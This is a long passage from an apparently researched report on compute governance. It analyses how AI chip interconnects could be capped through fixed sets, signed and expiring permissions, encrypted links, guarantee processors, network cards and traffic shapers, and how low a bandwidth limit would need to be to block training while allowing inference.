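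- 72 × 4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second
- 2.9 × 10¹⁷ × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations per year

DeepSeek-V3 makes a useful comparison because its developer published both the training time and the speed of the chips:

- 2.788 × 10⁶ GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4.32 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A single rack could therefore repeat the training in about six months. It would also have enough memory. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself, its gradient and the running averages that guide the corrections. For 671 billion parameters, that is about 10.7 TB. NVIDIA's current 72-GPU rack has 20 TB, which leaves some room for intermediate results.

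The next table extends the calculation to other sizes and to two legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and places extra duties on its developer. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Chips in the set | Operations per year | Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3 | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
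|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 years | 10 years | 99 years |
| 72 | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 months | 13 months | 11 years |
| 256 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 7 weeks | 4 months | 3 years |

At half the assumed speed, all the times would double. A rack of 72 chips could still train a model that competed with the leaders of late 2024, but it could not handle today's largest training runs. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators running at the speed of DeepSeek's chips performs about 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, which would take the rack about 41 years. One of Google's pods of 9,216 accelerators could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in less than a week, even if each chip ran at only a quarter of the assumed speed.

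Whether 72 is a good number depends on the purpose of the limit. A 72-chip rack comes fairly close to the bureau's aim of allowing only small and medium-scale training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is much stricter. It would cover any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s and require monitoring of every training run above 10²² operations. The rack would perform that many operations in less than ten hours, and even 16 of DeepSeek's H800s would take only 17 days. Enforcing this rule would therefore require some monitoring of the work inside any fixed set large enough to be useful.

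One argument for smaller sets is that training takes more memory than inference. An eight-GPU server with 2.1 TB of memory can hold a model of about a trillion parameters for inference, at two bytes per parameter. Training takes 16 bytes per parameter, so the same server has room to train a model of only about 130 billion. The owner could move some of this data into the server's ordinary memory, but training would be slower. A set of eight chips could therefore serve DeepSeek's model but would struggle to train it. Smaller sets would also serve models less efficiently, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* points out that sufficiently small pods would prevent the inference of large models as well.

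Many useful kinds of training would fit inside a set of any size. Ansari reports four ways around a threshold on training compute, including fine-tuning an existing model and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Both can need far less computing than the original training. Because the limit restricts the size of each cluster without reducing the total amount of computing, an owner with 1,400 sets could also train 1,400 separate models at once and keep the best.

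A set that is small enough today will also become too large over time. Chips and algorithms both improve, so developers need less and less hardware to reach a given dangerous capability, according to the CNAS working paper. The manufacturer could put fewer chips into the next generation of sets, but sets already sold would stay the same size. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computing over time, partly because an owner could split a large run into smaller tasks that each stay within the rules.

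## How would an adjustable cap with authenticated links work?

An adjustable cap lets an authority change how many chips an owner may connect, even after the chips have left the factory. This would remedy a weakness of the fixed set, whose size the manufacturer sets permanently. It also creates a new risk, because a chip might accept a forged instruction to raise its limit. The design therefore requires each chip to prove its identity to the chips it connects to, and each change of the cap to carry proof that the authority approved it.

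### Checking identities

O'Gara and colleagues give every chip a cryptographic identity, which other chips validate before exchanging data with it. They do not specify the procedure, but it could work much like attestation. Chip A sends chip B a fresh random number, and B returns it signed, with a certificate from the manufacturer confirming B's public key. A checks the signature and the certificate, and B then checks A in the same way. The link stays closed if a check fails or if either chip already has as many partners as its cap allows.

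O'Gara and colleagues introduce the cap as a limit on the total number of interconnected chips, or on the total bandwidth between them, but then explain it as a limit on how many others each chip can communicate with. The limit per chip is much easier to enforce, because a chip can count the chips it communicates with but cannot count those in the rest of the cluster. It is also much weaker, because those chips can connect to others in turn, so it doesn't limit the total number of connected chips.

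### Raising the cap

Only a trusted entity, such as a regulator, may authorise a change of the cap, but O'Gara and colleagues do not say what the authorisation would contain. A related design is more specific. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes "offline licensing", in which a chip stops computing unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The licence is a small signed file, and a permission to change a cap could have almost the same contents:

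| Field | Purpose in Petrie's licence | Use in a permission for a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | prevents the owner from using one licence on many chips | the same |
| Licence number | rises with each licence, so the chip can reject old ones | the same |
| Allowance | number of clock cycles the chip may run | the new cap and its expiry date |
| Signature | shows that the regulator issued the licence | the same |

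Signed permissions of this kind are already in commercial use. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence before they can use certain processor functions.

Suppose that a company may connect 72 chips and gets approval to connect 256 for three months. The change could go as follows:

1. The company sends the authority the device IDs of its chips and explains what it wants to do.
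2. For each chip, the authority signs a message with the device ID, the number 8, the cap of 256 and the expiry date.
3. The company delivers the messages by any route it likes. The chips need no internet connection, because the signature would reveal any alteration on the way.
4. Each chip checks that the signature matches the authority's public key, that the device ID is its own, that the cap is a plausible number, and that 8 is higher than the last number it accepted, which was 7.
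5. The chip records the number 8 in permanent memory and only then raises its cap.

In the last step, the chip records the number before it raises the cap. If it raised the cap first, the owner could cut the power between the two actions, and the chip would restart with no record of the message. O'Gara and colleagues warn designers about power cuts timed in this way.

### Lowering it again

The counter matters when the authority lowers the cap. Suppose that after a month the authority wants the company back at 72 chips, so it signs message 9. After accepting message 9, a chip closes its links to the surplus partners and rejects any message with a lower number, so the company can't restore the higher cap by reloading message 8. A training run on 256 chips would crash when the links close, so the authority might announce the date in advance to give the company time to save its work.

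But the company delivers the messages, and it has no reason to deliver message 9. If it doesn't, the chip will keep applying the old message, and the counter doesn't prevent this.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same difficulty with updating the rules on a guarantee processor, a separate processor that would check an AI chip's traffic. An operator who dislikes a new rule can choose not to install it. The paper proposes blocking the chip unless it regularly receives a fresh licence, for example every three months. With a cap, message 8 would lapse on its expiry date and the chip would fall back to a low default. The authority could then lower any cap by not renewing the permission, though it would have to wait for the current one to expire.

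In O'Gara and colleagues' design, chips check the cap periodically and limit or shut down communication if the cap has been lowered. If the check depends on a message from outside, the chip has to treat a missing message as a lower cap, because otherwise the owner could keep the old cap by unplugging a cable.

Permissions that expire sooner let the authority react faster, but they create more work for everyone and use up memory more quickly. One-time fuses can safely record the number of the last permission, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each permission used one bit, 100 bits would last 25 years with quarterly permissions but less than two years with weekly ones. Ordinary flash memory has far more room, but an owner can usually write to it from outside the chip, and could restore a copy made before the chip had recorded the latest permission.

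The chip also needs a way to tell when a permission has expired. Petrie's design counts clock cycles, which every AI chip can do. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which at an assumed 1.8 billion cycles per second would last:

- 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.8 × 10⁹ ≈ 560,000 seconds, or about six and a half days

But a chip that is switched off uses no cycles, so an owner could stockpile licences and keep running the chip long after the regulator had stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before granting more. O'Gara and colleagues propose a real-time clock, which would deal with stockpiling directly because every licence would expire on a fixed date. The clock would have to keep running without outside power, and the owner must not be able to set it back.

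For chips without secure memory, Petrie offers another method. At each start-up, the chip generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs it. An old answer can't be reused because the next request will contain different data. The regulator must therefore be able to respond whenever a chip restarts, and if its servers failed, every restarted chip would stay at the low default.

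### Who signs?

Anyone who steals the authority's private key can raise the cap on every chip that trusts the authority. Petrie therefore suggests that several regulators sign each licence, or that a chip accept a licence signed by a fraction of them, such as two thirds. Petrie and colleagues propose a similar rule for the guarantee processor, whose updates would need signatures from k of n authorised parties. An update could change the list of parties and the number of signatures required.

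The choice of k decides who can obstruct whom. Take five governments:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that block a permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against theft. But because permissions expire, it lets any one government reduce every other government's clusters to the default size by refusing to sign. If only three signatures were required, three governments would have to refuse. A group of allies could still do that, so a state outside the group would have good reason to worry.

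The default cluster size limits the damage. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, which might include only a maximum cluster size. The signatories could then refuse to permit large clusters but could not turn the chips off. The default would have to be large enough for an owner to tolerate and small enough to be safe, and choosing the size of a fixed set poses the same difficulty.

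Requiring more signatures does not help if an attacker can make the chip skip the check. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether remotely adjustable caps can be built without creating weaknesses that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit. A fixed set that doesn't allow repairs avoids this risk because it has no command for raising the limit.

### Encrypting the links

If a chip encrypts everything it sends to other chips, only a chip with the right key can read the data. This makes it useless to move a cable to another chip after the identity check. Whoever controls how keys are distributed decides which chips can exchange readable data, however the owner arranges the cables.

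Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out a procedure for forming an encrypted cluster. It combines the slow public-key methods used for signatures with faster encryption in which sender and receiver share one secret key:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. The guarantee processor on each node makes a list of the devices to which its node will send.
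3. It asks an outside authority for permission. The authority returns a certificate of approval and the recipients' public keys, and can attach a limit on bandwidth or time.
4. The processor generates a random secret key for the session.
5. It encrypts this session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients recover the session key with their private keys, and can check that the sender has approval too.
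7. Both sides load the session key into their encryption hardware, and the data starts to flow.

The authority exercises control in the third step, where it can refuse to approve a recipient. It never sees the data or the session keys, but it does learn the layout of every cluster, which some owners would consider a trade secret. Petrie and Aarne also describe a decentralised version, in which each processor looks up public keys in a local table. This keeps the layout private, but no outside party approves the cluster, so the processors would have to apply a size limit themselves.

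Each chip uses a single session key for everything it sends, instead of a separate key for each recipient. AI chips often send the same data to many others, and with a single key they need to encrypt it only once. In a cluster of 256 chips that all communicate with one another, this takes 256 keys, compared with 32,640 if every pair had its own. But an attacker who breaks into one chip obtains the keys of all the chips that send to it, and can read their messages or forge new ones. To make forgery harder, Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with their private keys, which the recipients do not have.

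Some modern switches reduce traffic by adding up gradients as they pass through. If the links are encrypted, these switches would need keys to read the gradients before adding them, and they would need the same protection as the chips.

The encrypted cluster still has to send out some unencrypted data, because users want answers in plain text, and an owner could disguise gradients as answers. Encryption determines which chips belong together, but the cluster still needs a cap on how fast data can leave. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), another part of the same series, therefore requires a small cluster to verify its maximum outgoing bandwidth as well as its configuration. Petrie and colleagues would exempt data that only the same cluster can decrypt, so that an owner could save backups at full speed but couldn't feed them to another cluster. They suggest that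 the chips might also lift the limit for a trusted workload that a regulator has signed, such as inference on a model known to be safe.

### What the hardware can already do

NVIDIA's H100 has dedicated circuits to encrypt traffic over PCIe, the standard connection between an accelerator and the server's ordinary processor. They use AES-GCM, a widely used method that hides data and reveals any change to it. NVIDIA added them for confidential computing, which lets customers run software on a cloud company's machines without letting the company see their data. Network cards commonly include such circuits too, and Petrie and Aarne report speeds of up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second for modern cards.

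The faster links between GPUs are harder to encrypt because they carry much more data. O'Gara and colleagues expected NVIDIA to add encryption to NVLink, since confidential computing across several GPUs would probably require it. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that NVIDIA had suggested this might be possible on Blackwell chips but had published no details. NVIDIA now advertises that Blackwell protects NVLink traffic. Industry groups have also included encryption in two open standards published in 2025, UALink for links between accelerators and Ultra Ethernet for the wider network.

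Petrie and Aarne estimate how much work full encryption of NVLink would add on an H100. They assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, and compare the total with the chip's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

- 900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 operations per byte ≈ 6.8 × 10¹³ operations per second
- 6.8 × 10¹³ ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3%

The same estimate for PCIe is about 0.5%. These figures roughly indicate how much extra circuitry and power a chip would need, but they don't measure lost speed. The delay could be very small, because AES-GCM lets a chip prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives. However, the H100's existing PCIe encryption causes some delay.

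The overhead of encryption thus looks manageable, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to accept it. But their products have no link to an outside authority. Confidential computing protects the customer's secrets, so the chips encrypt data for any partner the customer chooses. To enforce a cap, a chip would have to block connections to any partner the authority hadn't approved, even when the chip's owner wanted the connection, and block high-speed transmission of unencrypted data.

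### Occasional checks instead of full encryption

If encrypting all traffic proved too expensive, chips could authenticate only some of it. O'Gara and colleagues mention occasional random identity challenges as a fallback but expect them to be less secure. Petrie and colleagues consider such schemes more complicated and more open to unexpected attacks.

The protection depends on what the chips check. If a chip merely asks its partner to prove its identity from time to time, the owner can leave the approved partner connected to answer the questions while an unapproved chip supplies the data. It would be better to check the data itself. After a batch of messages has passed, for example, the sender could transmit authentication codes for a secretly chosen sample, and the receiver could compare them with what arrived. If the chips sampled one message in a thousand, the chance of catching an owner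 who had replaced some of the messages would be:

| Messages replaced | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

Training involves so many messages that an owner who inserted false data would soon get caught. But the chips would still be sending readable data, so an unapproved chip could intercept all of it and copy the model. It could not take a full part in the training, because sending gradients back would risk detection.

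### Why counting partners is not enough

Authenticated, encrypted links enforce whatever rule the designers choose, even a bad one. Suppose the rule allows each chip two partners. Four chips can then form a ring, each receiving data from the chip on its left and sending data to the chip on its right. Say they need to average four gradients, simplified here to the single numbers 3, 5, 2 and 6. Each chip sends its own number to the right, then twice passes on the number it has just received. After these three rounds, every chip has all four numbers and can work out the average, which is 4, without having had more than two partners.

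The same method works for any number of chips. Engineers use rings for gradient synchronisation in ordinary clusters, because they can divide the gradient into pieces that all travel at once. With N chips, each one sends:

- 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × the size of the gradient

In a ring of four chips, each chip sends 1.5 times the size of the gradient, and in a ring of 100,000 it sends just under twice the size. Longer rings therefore need little more bandwidth per chip. They add a modest delay because the data passes through more chips. If each transfer takes five microseconds, the 199,998 transfers around a ring of 100,000 chips would add about one second to each training step.

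A large model doesn't fit on a single chip, so it also needs other connections, but only a few per chip. In a grid, each chip could have two neighbours for pipeline parallelism and two for averaging gradients. In Google's pods of 9,216 accelerators, each chip links directly to only six neighbours. A regulator who capped each chip at six partners, expecting clusters of seven chips, could end up with clusters of several thousand.

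A closed list of members bounds the cluster. Petrie and colleagues describe a version where chips communicate slowly by default. When the owner wants a cluster, the chips in it confirm with one another that they all have the same list of members and that their combined speed is below a threshold. They open their fast links to one another only after both checks pass, and traffic to any other chip stays slow.

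If two chips can connect at full speed only when both hold the same list and both appear on it, then all chips linked at full speed, directly or through other chips, must be on the same list. A list of 72 chips therefore limits the cluster to 72, whatever the shape of the network. Connecting 100,000 chips in a ring would require a list of 100,000, which the chips would reject.

A shared key could enforce the list. The members would agree on one secret key and use it for all their fast traffic, so outsiders could neither read the data nor add to it. Each chip would have to be limited to one group key at a time, because a chip with two could pass data between the groups. The group would also need a new key whenever a member left.

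The chips also need a rule for changing groups. Each GPU in NVIDIA's current 72-GPU rack has about 280 GB of memory, so five of them could hold a full gradient of DeepSeek-V3. If chips could switch groups within minutes, an owner could get around the cap by using five of them to carry gradients from one group to another. To prevent this, a chip could erase its memory before joining a new group, or wait long enough to make carrying data this way useless.

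This arrangement solves two of the fixed set's problems. When a chip breaks, the owner can form a new group with a replacement, without asking anyone to sign a new list. And because the threshold applies to combined speed instead of the number of chips, it does not loosen as hardware improves. If the threshold equals the speed of 72 of today's chips, an owner can connect only 36 chips that are twice as fast. The authority could also lower the threshold as algorithms improve, by letting old permissions expire.

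The guarantee holds only if nobody can copy a key out of a chip or relay traffic through a member of the group. One copied group key would let any number of outside chips join the group and communicate at full speed, and the genuine members could not tell that they were outsiders.

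## Which part of the machine should hold the limit?

The limit could go inside the AI chip, in a second processor beside it, or in the network equipment that connects the servers. The best place depends mainly on who guards the machines. If inspectors watch a data centre, a simple device at the exit of each pod could enforce the limit without changes to the chips. If the owner can move, resell or take apart the chips unobserved, the limit has to be part of the chip, which usually means waiting for a new design. Programmable network cards are a possible compromise, because operators can replace them and they already handle the traffic that leaves a server.

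### The local view

Any device that could enforce the limit has little information about the rest of the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues note that a server's ordinary processor can detect its own network connections but may not have information about the overall layout. Network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. A cable from a switch may lead to one server or, through another switch, to thousands. A rule such as "no more than 72 chips" applies to the whole cluster, so no single device can count the chips it covers.

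One way around this is to combine the local views by having every card and switch sign a list of its direct neighbours. Each cable should then appear on two lists, one from each end, so a cable on only one list would lead to a device that had not reported. But an ordinary switch has no key to sign with, so the owner would have to replace it or let an inspector check it. The shared membership lists described in the previous section avoid this problem because each chip only has to check its own partners.

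A cap on the data rate removes the need to count chips. A network card can measure the bytes passing through it and delay any excess, whatever lies at the other end of the cable. If every route out of a pod is slow enough, it matters much less how many pods the owner connects. An inspector still has to establish which cables leave the pod, but that is easier than checking the layout of a whole data centre.

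A local device can still get the rate wrong, because a pod usually has many network connections. In the worked example from the first section, each of 72 chips sends 20 kilobytes of text per second, or 1.44 MB/s for the whole pod. If each chip had its own network card capped at 20 kilobytes per second, a pod that sent all its answers through one card would run at a 72nd of the intended rate. If each card were instead capped at 1.44 MB/s, the pod could send 104 MB/s by using all of them, and a full gradient of DeepSeek-R1 would take under four hours to send instead of eleven days. The cards would have to share one allowance, or all the traffic would have to leave through a single device that measured the total.

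### Inside the chip

Fast links begin and end in circuits on the chip, so these circuits are the most direct place for a cap. A manufacturer can fix a lower link speed before sale, as Nvidia did with the H800. A cap that applies only at the edge of a pod is harder to implement, because the chip has to distinguish chips in its own pod from those outside it.

Slowing the data takes very little circuitry. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a simulation study from Princeton University, includes a rate limiter based on credits. A counter issues one credit every so many clock cycles. A block of 256 bits (32 bytes) can leave only if a credit is available, and otherwise waits in a buffer. The researchers placed the limiter on data leaving a cache inside the chip, but say that it would also suit other buffers. On an outgoing link, at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles per second,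 the arithmetic would be:

- 32 bytes × 1.41 × 10⁹ cycles per second ≈ 45 GB/s without a limit
- 45 GB/s ÷ 1 MB/s ≈ 45,000 cycles between blocks for a cap of 1 MB/s

The counter would need 16 bits, compared with three in the study's example, and the whole limiter would need fewer than 300 one-bit storage elements. Controlling who can change the setting is the difficult part.

The study was about slowing a chip while it runs, in case an AI system on it behaves dangerously. The researchers restricted the memory system, not the links between chips, and their "interconnect" is the network inside one chip. They simulated an A100 running two matrix multiplications, one typical of reading a user's prompt and the other of generating an answer. The table shows how much performance fell when they cut each resource to an eighth of its normal level or made the delay eight times longer. The L2 cache,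 which all the chip's cores share, stores recently used data.

| What the researchers restricted | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when generating an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clock of the chip's internal network | 87% | 59% |
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay of the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Rate at which the L2 cache sends data | 66% | 19% |
| Access to the small memory in each core | 63% | 17% |
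| Bandwidth of the main memory | 34% | 51% |

Reducing the cache made reading prompts five times slower but barely affected the generation of answers. Training, like reading prompts, consists largely of big matrix multiplications, so a smaller cache might slow training while leaving answer generation mostly unaffected. The researchers did not simulate training, however. Because this throttle slows each chip separately, it needs no information about the cluster. But it also doesn't stop chips from working together, so an owner could compensate by using five times as many.

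Performance settled quickly, within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or 4 to 57 microseconds at the A100's speed. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds for the longest case, apparently a mistake in the units. Each of the four preferred restrictions needed roughly 10,000 storage elements or fewer. The results are for a modelled chip, and the study assumes that an attacker cannot alter the real one.

Adding a cap to chips already in use would require new firmware. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, some of which have access to the entire GPU. Firmware on these cores could monitor the chip directly, and an attacker would find it hard to alter signals that never leave the chip. But only the manufacturer can sign the firmware, and outside auditors would struggle to verify what it does on a proprietary chip. Owners of uncapped chips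 also have little reason to install the firmware.

Existing performance counters could supply some of the measurements. Ansari reports that the H100 counts operations, memory accesses and traffic over both NVLink and PCIe, and that designers could add logic to compare these counts with a licensed maximum. This is the cheapest of the on-chip options, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined owner. NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them. The counters also combine permitted and restricted traffic. On an H100, the PCIe count includes both data bound for other servers and data that goes only to the server's own processor.

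### Thousands of small locks

If one circuit enforces the limit, an attacker has to defeat only that circuit. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading thousands of "security blocks" across the chip. Each block performs a small but essential part of the chip's work, and only with a licence:

1. When the chip starts, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a random number.
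2. The owner passes this number to the authority, which signs a licence for it.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits, then raises its allowance.
4. Every operation uses up one unit. When none are left, the block stops working.

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, Petrie puts the total at just under 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would take up little of an H100, which has 80 billion:

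- 10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 × 10⁹ = 0.5%

Petrie designed the blocks as an off-switch for the whole chip. But one suggested task for a block is to route packets, sending each one left or right according to the first bit of its address. If the blocks controlled the switches on a chip's outgoing links, the allowance would be a number of packets, and each licence would cap the total bytes sent. With 32-byte packets, an allowance of one billion would let 32 GB through. The designers could leave a slow path open, so a chip without a licence would lose its fast links but keep working.

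An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ansari objects that the blocks lie exposed across the surface of the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Each block also needs its own licence, so an owner of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would have to deliver a billion licences at every renewal.

Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate work. A chip with spare links could tolerate a few broken blocks, but it would have to shut down the link that each broken block controlled. If it routed data around the broken block instead, an attacker could remove the limit on a link by destroying its block.

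### A second processor at the door

The guarantee processor puts enforcement in one place. In Petrie and colleagues' version, it sits between the accelerator and everything outside, with both in a tamper-proof enclosure. Data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The processor can identify the recipient, count the bytes, and then encrypt, delay or block the data. It does not have to rely on the accelerator's reports, because it can measure the traffic itself and use its own clock.

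Petrie and colleagues prefer to put the limit in a guarantee processor on a separate chip. Outsiders can audit a small open-source processor much more easily than a closed accelerator, and manufacturers can use the same design with different accelerators. But someone could divert accelerators before a factory adds the guarantee processor, and then use them without restrictions. To prevent this, the manufacturer could pair the two chips cryptographically, so that the accelerator would not run without the guarantee processor. Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would also make diversion harder, but it would require the manufacturer's help and a new chip design.

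Ansari calls it an open engineering question how much passing all the data through a guarantee processor would slow the accelerator. The slowdown depends heavily on which data the processor has to handle. If the pod is NVIDIA's current 72-GPU rack, a guarantee processor that handled only traffic leaving the rack would need about a ninth of the capacity required for traffic inside it. The processor also wouldn't need much computing power, because an interconnect limit mainly requires counting and signature checking. Petrie and Aarne would like it to check samples of the accelerator's calculations too, which would take about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip.

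Prototypes exist for parts of the idea. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept made from standard components for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power consumption. Power readings can help identify the kind of work a chip is doing, but they don't show where it sends its data.

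If the limit depends on one processor, the processor's designer could bypass it through a hidden back door. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs of countries could each supply a processor built to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could loosen the limit alone, but both would have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs.

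This protection makes breakdowns more common. Petrie and Aarne describe an alternative with three processors that decide by majority vote. If each processor had a 1% chance of failing in a year, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose:

- with two processors that must agree: about 2,000 accelerators a year
- with three processors and a majority vote: about 30 accelerators a year

These figures assume that failures are independent and that nobody repairs a faulty processor during the year. The voting version keeps more machines running, but two colluding manufacturers could outvote the third.

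### Network cards and switches

A guarantee processor can be put on the network card without changing the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider the card a strong candidate because it lies on the main route between servers. Some cards, such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, are already programmable. Operators can also switch card suppliers, as Amazon does by fitting its own cards in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. Amazon also uses cards as a security boundary between its customers' virtual machines and its own systems.

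More powerful network cards contain a data-processing unit (DPU). Byrne's *AMD's New Pensando DPU Cuts Power* describes a DPU as a programmable processor for a network card, with at least one Ethernet port and a fast PCIe connection. AMD's *High-Performance Front-End Networking* claims that some of the largest data centres have widely adopted the company's version. The hardware for a programmable limiter is therefore on sale, but it is currently used to manage and secure traffic for the operator, not to restrict the operator.

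In NVIDIA's rack, the 72 GPUs communicate over NVLink, and network cards carry their traffic to other racks. A cap on the cards would therefore limit communication between these 72-GPU pods but not within them. The same cap would restrict Google's chips much less, because their pods are far larger.

The cap would have to cover every network card in the server. Many servers have one network for traffic between accelerators and another, called the front end, for users and storage, and often a third connection for remote management. Even a management port of 1 gigabit per second can carry 125 MB/s, about 87 times the inference traffic in the worked example. The owner could also replace a capped card with an ordinary one, unless the accelerator worked only with approved cards or an enclosure prevented the swap.

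Another replaceable part is the module that manages the server and monitors its power supply. Petrie and Aarne note that this module is easier to replace than a network card because the accelerator's performance depends less on it. However, the main data does not pass through the module, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings. It would suit monitoring better than limiting traffic.

Each switch connects many servers, so putting the limit in switches would involve fewer devices. A switch can add up the traffic from all the machines attached to it, which partly solves the problem of sharing an allowance. But large clusters usually have several routes between servers, and every switch on the border would have to apply the limit. Some switches also carry traffic unrelated to AI, and O'Gara and colleagues ask how a restriction could avoid disrupting it.

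Cluster-management software offers the most complete view of the system, because operators already use it to monitor and organise the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues call it the easiest solution when the owner is cooperative. They doubt that a regulator could require it without making tampering easy, or that one system could cover all the layouts and suppliers in use. Trusted execution environments could provide evidence that a server ran the approved software, but they would not stop the owner from running something else.

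### One narrow exit

A traffic shaper at the pod boundary, which delays data to keep it within a set rate, would avoid much of this complexity. If a pod's only connection to the outside passed through one shaper, the shaper could measure the pod's total traffic without any information about the chips inside or the network beyond.

Network engineers commonly use a method called a token bucket, which works like the credits in the Princeton study. The device adds credits at a steady rate and spends one for each byte it lets through. Unused credits accumulate up to a maximum, which determines how large a burst the device allows. Petrie and colleagues suggest defining a limit as an average over several days, so that an owner could move data quickly at the beginning and end of a job. At 1.44 MB/s, a pod would save enough credits to load DeepSeek-R1, at one byte per parameter, in:

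- 671 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 1.44 × 10⁶ bytes per second ≈ 5.4 days

The model could then arrive in seconds over a fast link. The same allowance for outgoing data would let a gradient of that size leave every 5.4 days, so the outgoing bucket should be much smaller. The shaper must also keep its credit count through a power cut, or restart with none. If it restarted with a full bucket, the owner could refill the bucket by switching the device off and on.

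To enforce the limit even when it breaks, the shaper would have to cut off the pod. Manufacturers often build in-line network equipment to do the opposite and let data straight through during a fault, because customers don't want to lose their connection. Two shapers in parallel, each with half the allowance, would keep the pod connected at half the allowed rate if one failed.

### Guarded sites and travelling chips

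The table compares the candidates. The last column assumes the likely effect of an ordinary breakdown, not an attack.

| Place | What it can measure | Who controls it | Suitable for existing machines? | Effect of a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link circuits and firmware | traffic on the chip's own links | the manufacturer, by signing firmware | only through new firmware | the chip loses fast links |
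| Performance counters | the chip's total traffic and computation | anyone who controls the firmware interface | yes, but enforcement needs extra logic | the count is wrong or missing |
| Security blocks | packets or operations in each block | whoever signs the licences | no | part of the chip stops |
| Guarantee processor | all data that passes through it | the parties that sign its updates | possibly, as an added or replacement part | the accelerator loses contact |
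| Network card or DPU | traffic leaving through that card | whoever signs the card's firmware | yes | the server loses a connection |
| Switch | traffic from all attached machines | the site operator | yes | several servers may lose contact |
| Management software | the layout of the cluster | the owner | yes | the limit disappears |
| Traffic shaper | total traffic of one pod | whoever guards the site | yes | the pod loses contact |

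External devices are few and easy to test. A site with 100,000 accelerators in pods of 72 would need about 1,400 shapers. An inspector could connect a computer to each side of a shaper, use up any saved credits, and time a 1 GB transfer. At 1.44 MB/s, the transfer should take almost 12 minutes. Checking a limit inside a chip is much harder. Petrie recommends auditing the design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of the finished chips.

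But the shaper restricts only one cable, and the owner can lay another. The test is therefore useful only if guards, seals or cameras ensure that data has no other route out of the pod. Like the slow cables described earlier, shapers suit exported chips only if the importing country allows permanent supervision.

A limit built into the chip needs no guarded site, but new chips take time to develop, and the older, unrestricted ones will remain in use for years after that. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because a flaw in the chip's permanent circuits affects every copy sold, whereas an operator can replace a faulty shaper in an afternoon.

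Limits in the chip could work together with traffic shapers between pods. A chip could have a low default speed and need a permission that expires every few days to use its fast links. If the authority issued these permissions only to chips at a guarded site, where shapers controlled traffic between pods, a stolen or resold chip would return to the low speed when its last permission expired.

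## How low must the limit be to stop training and still allow inference?

A workable limit has to be above the rate that inference needs and far below the rate that training needs. Published values for a pod range from 0.1 to 1,000 MB/s, and one reading of an early figure would allow 72,000 MB/s. The values differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about what the owner may still do and the minimum communication a forbidden training run would need. A pod that exchanges only text with its users needs a few megabytes per second at most. But operators now often move other data between machines to serve a model, and a limit loose enough for that traffic would also allow some kinds of training.

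### Starting from what training needs

In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues left the best value for the limit to further research. That November, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart worked through an example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Their example uses a pod of 128 H100s, the number Meta used for each copy of the model during most of its training.

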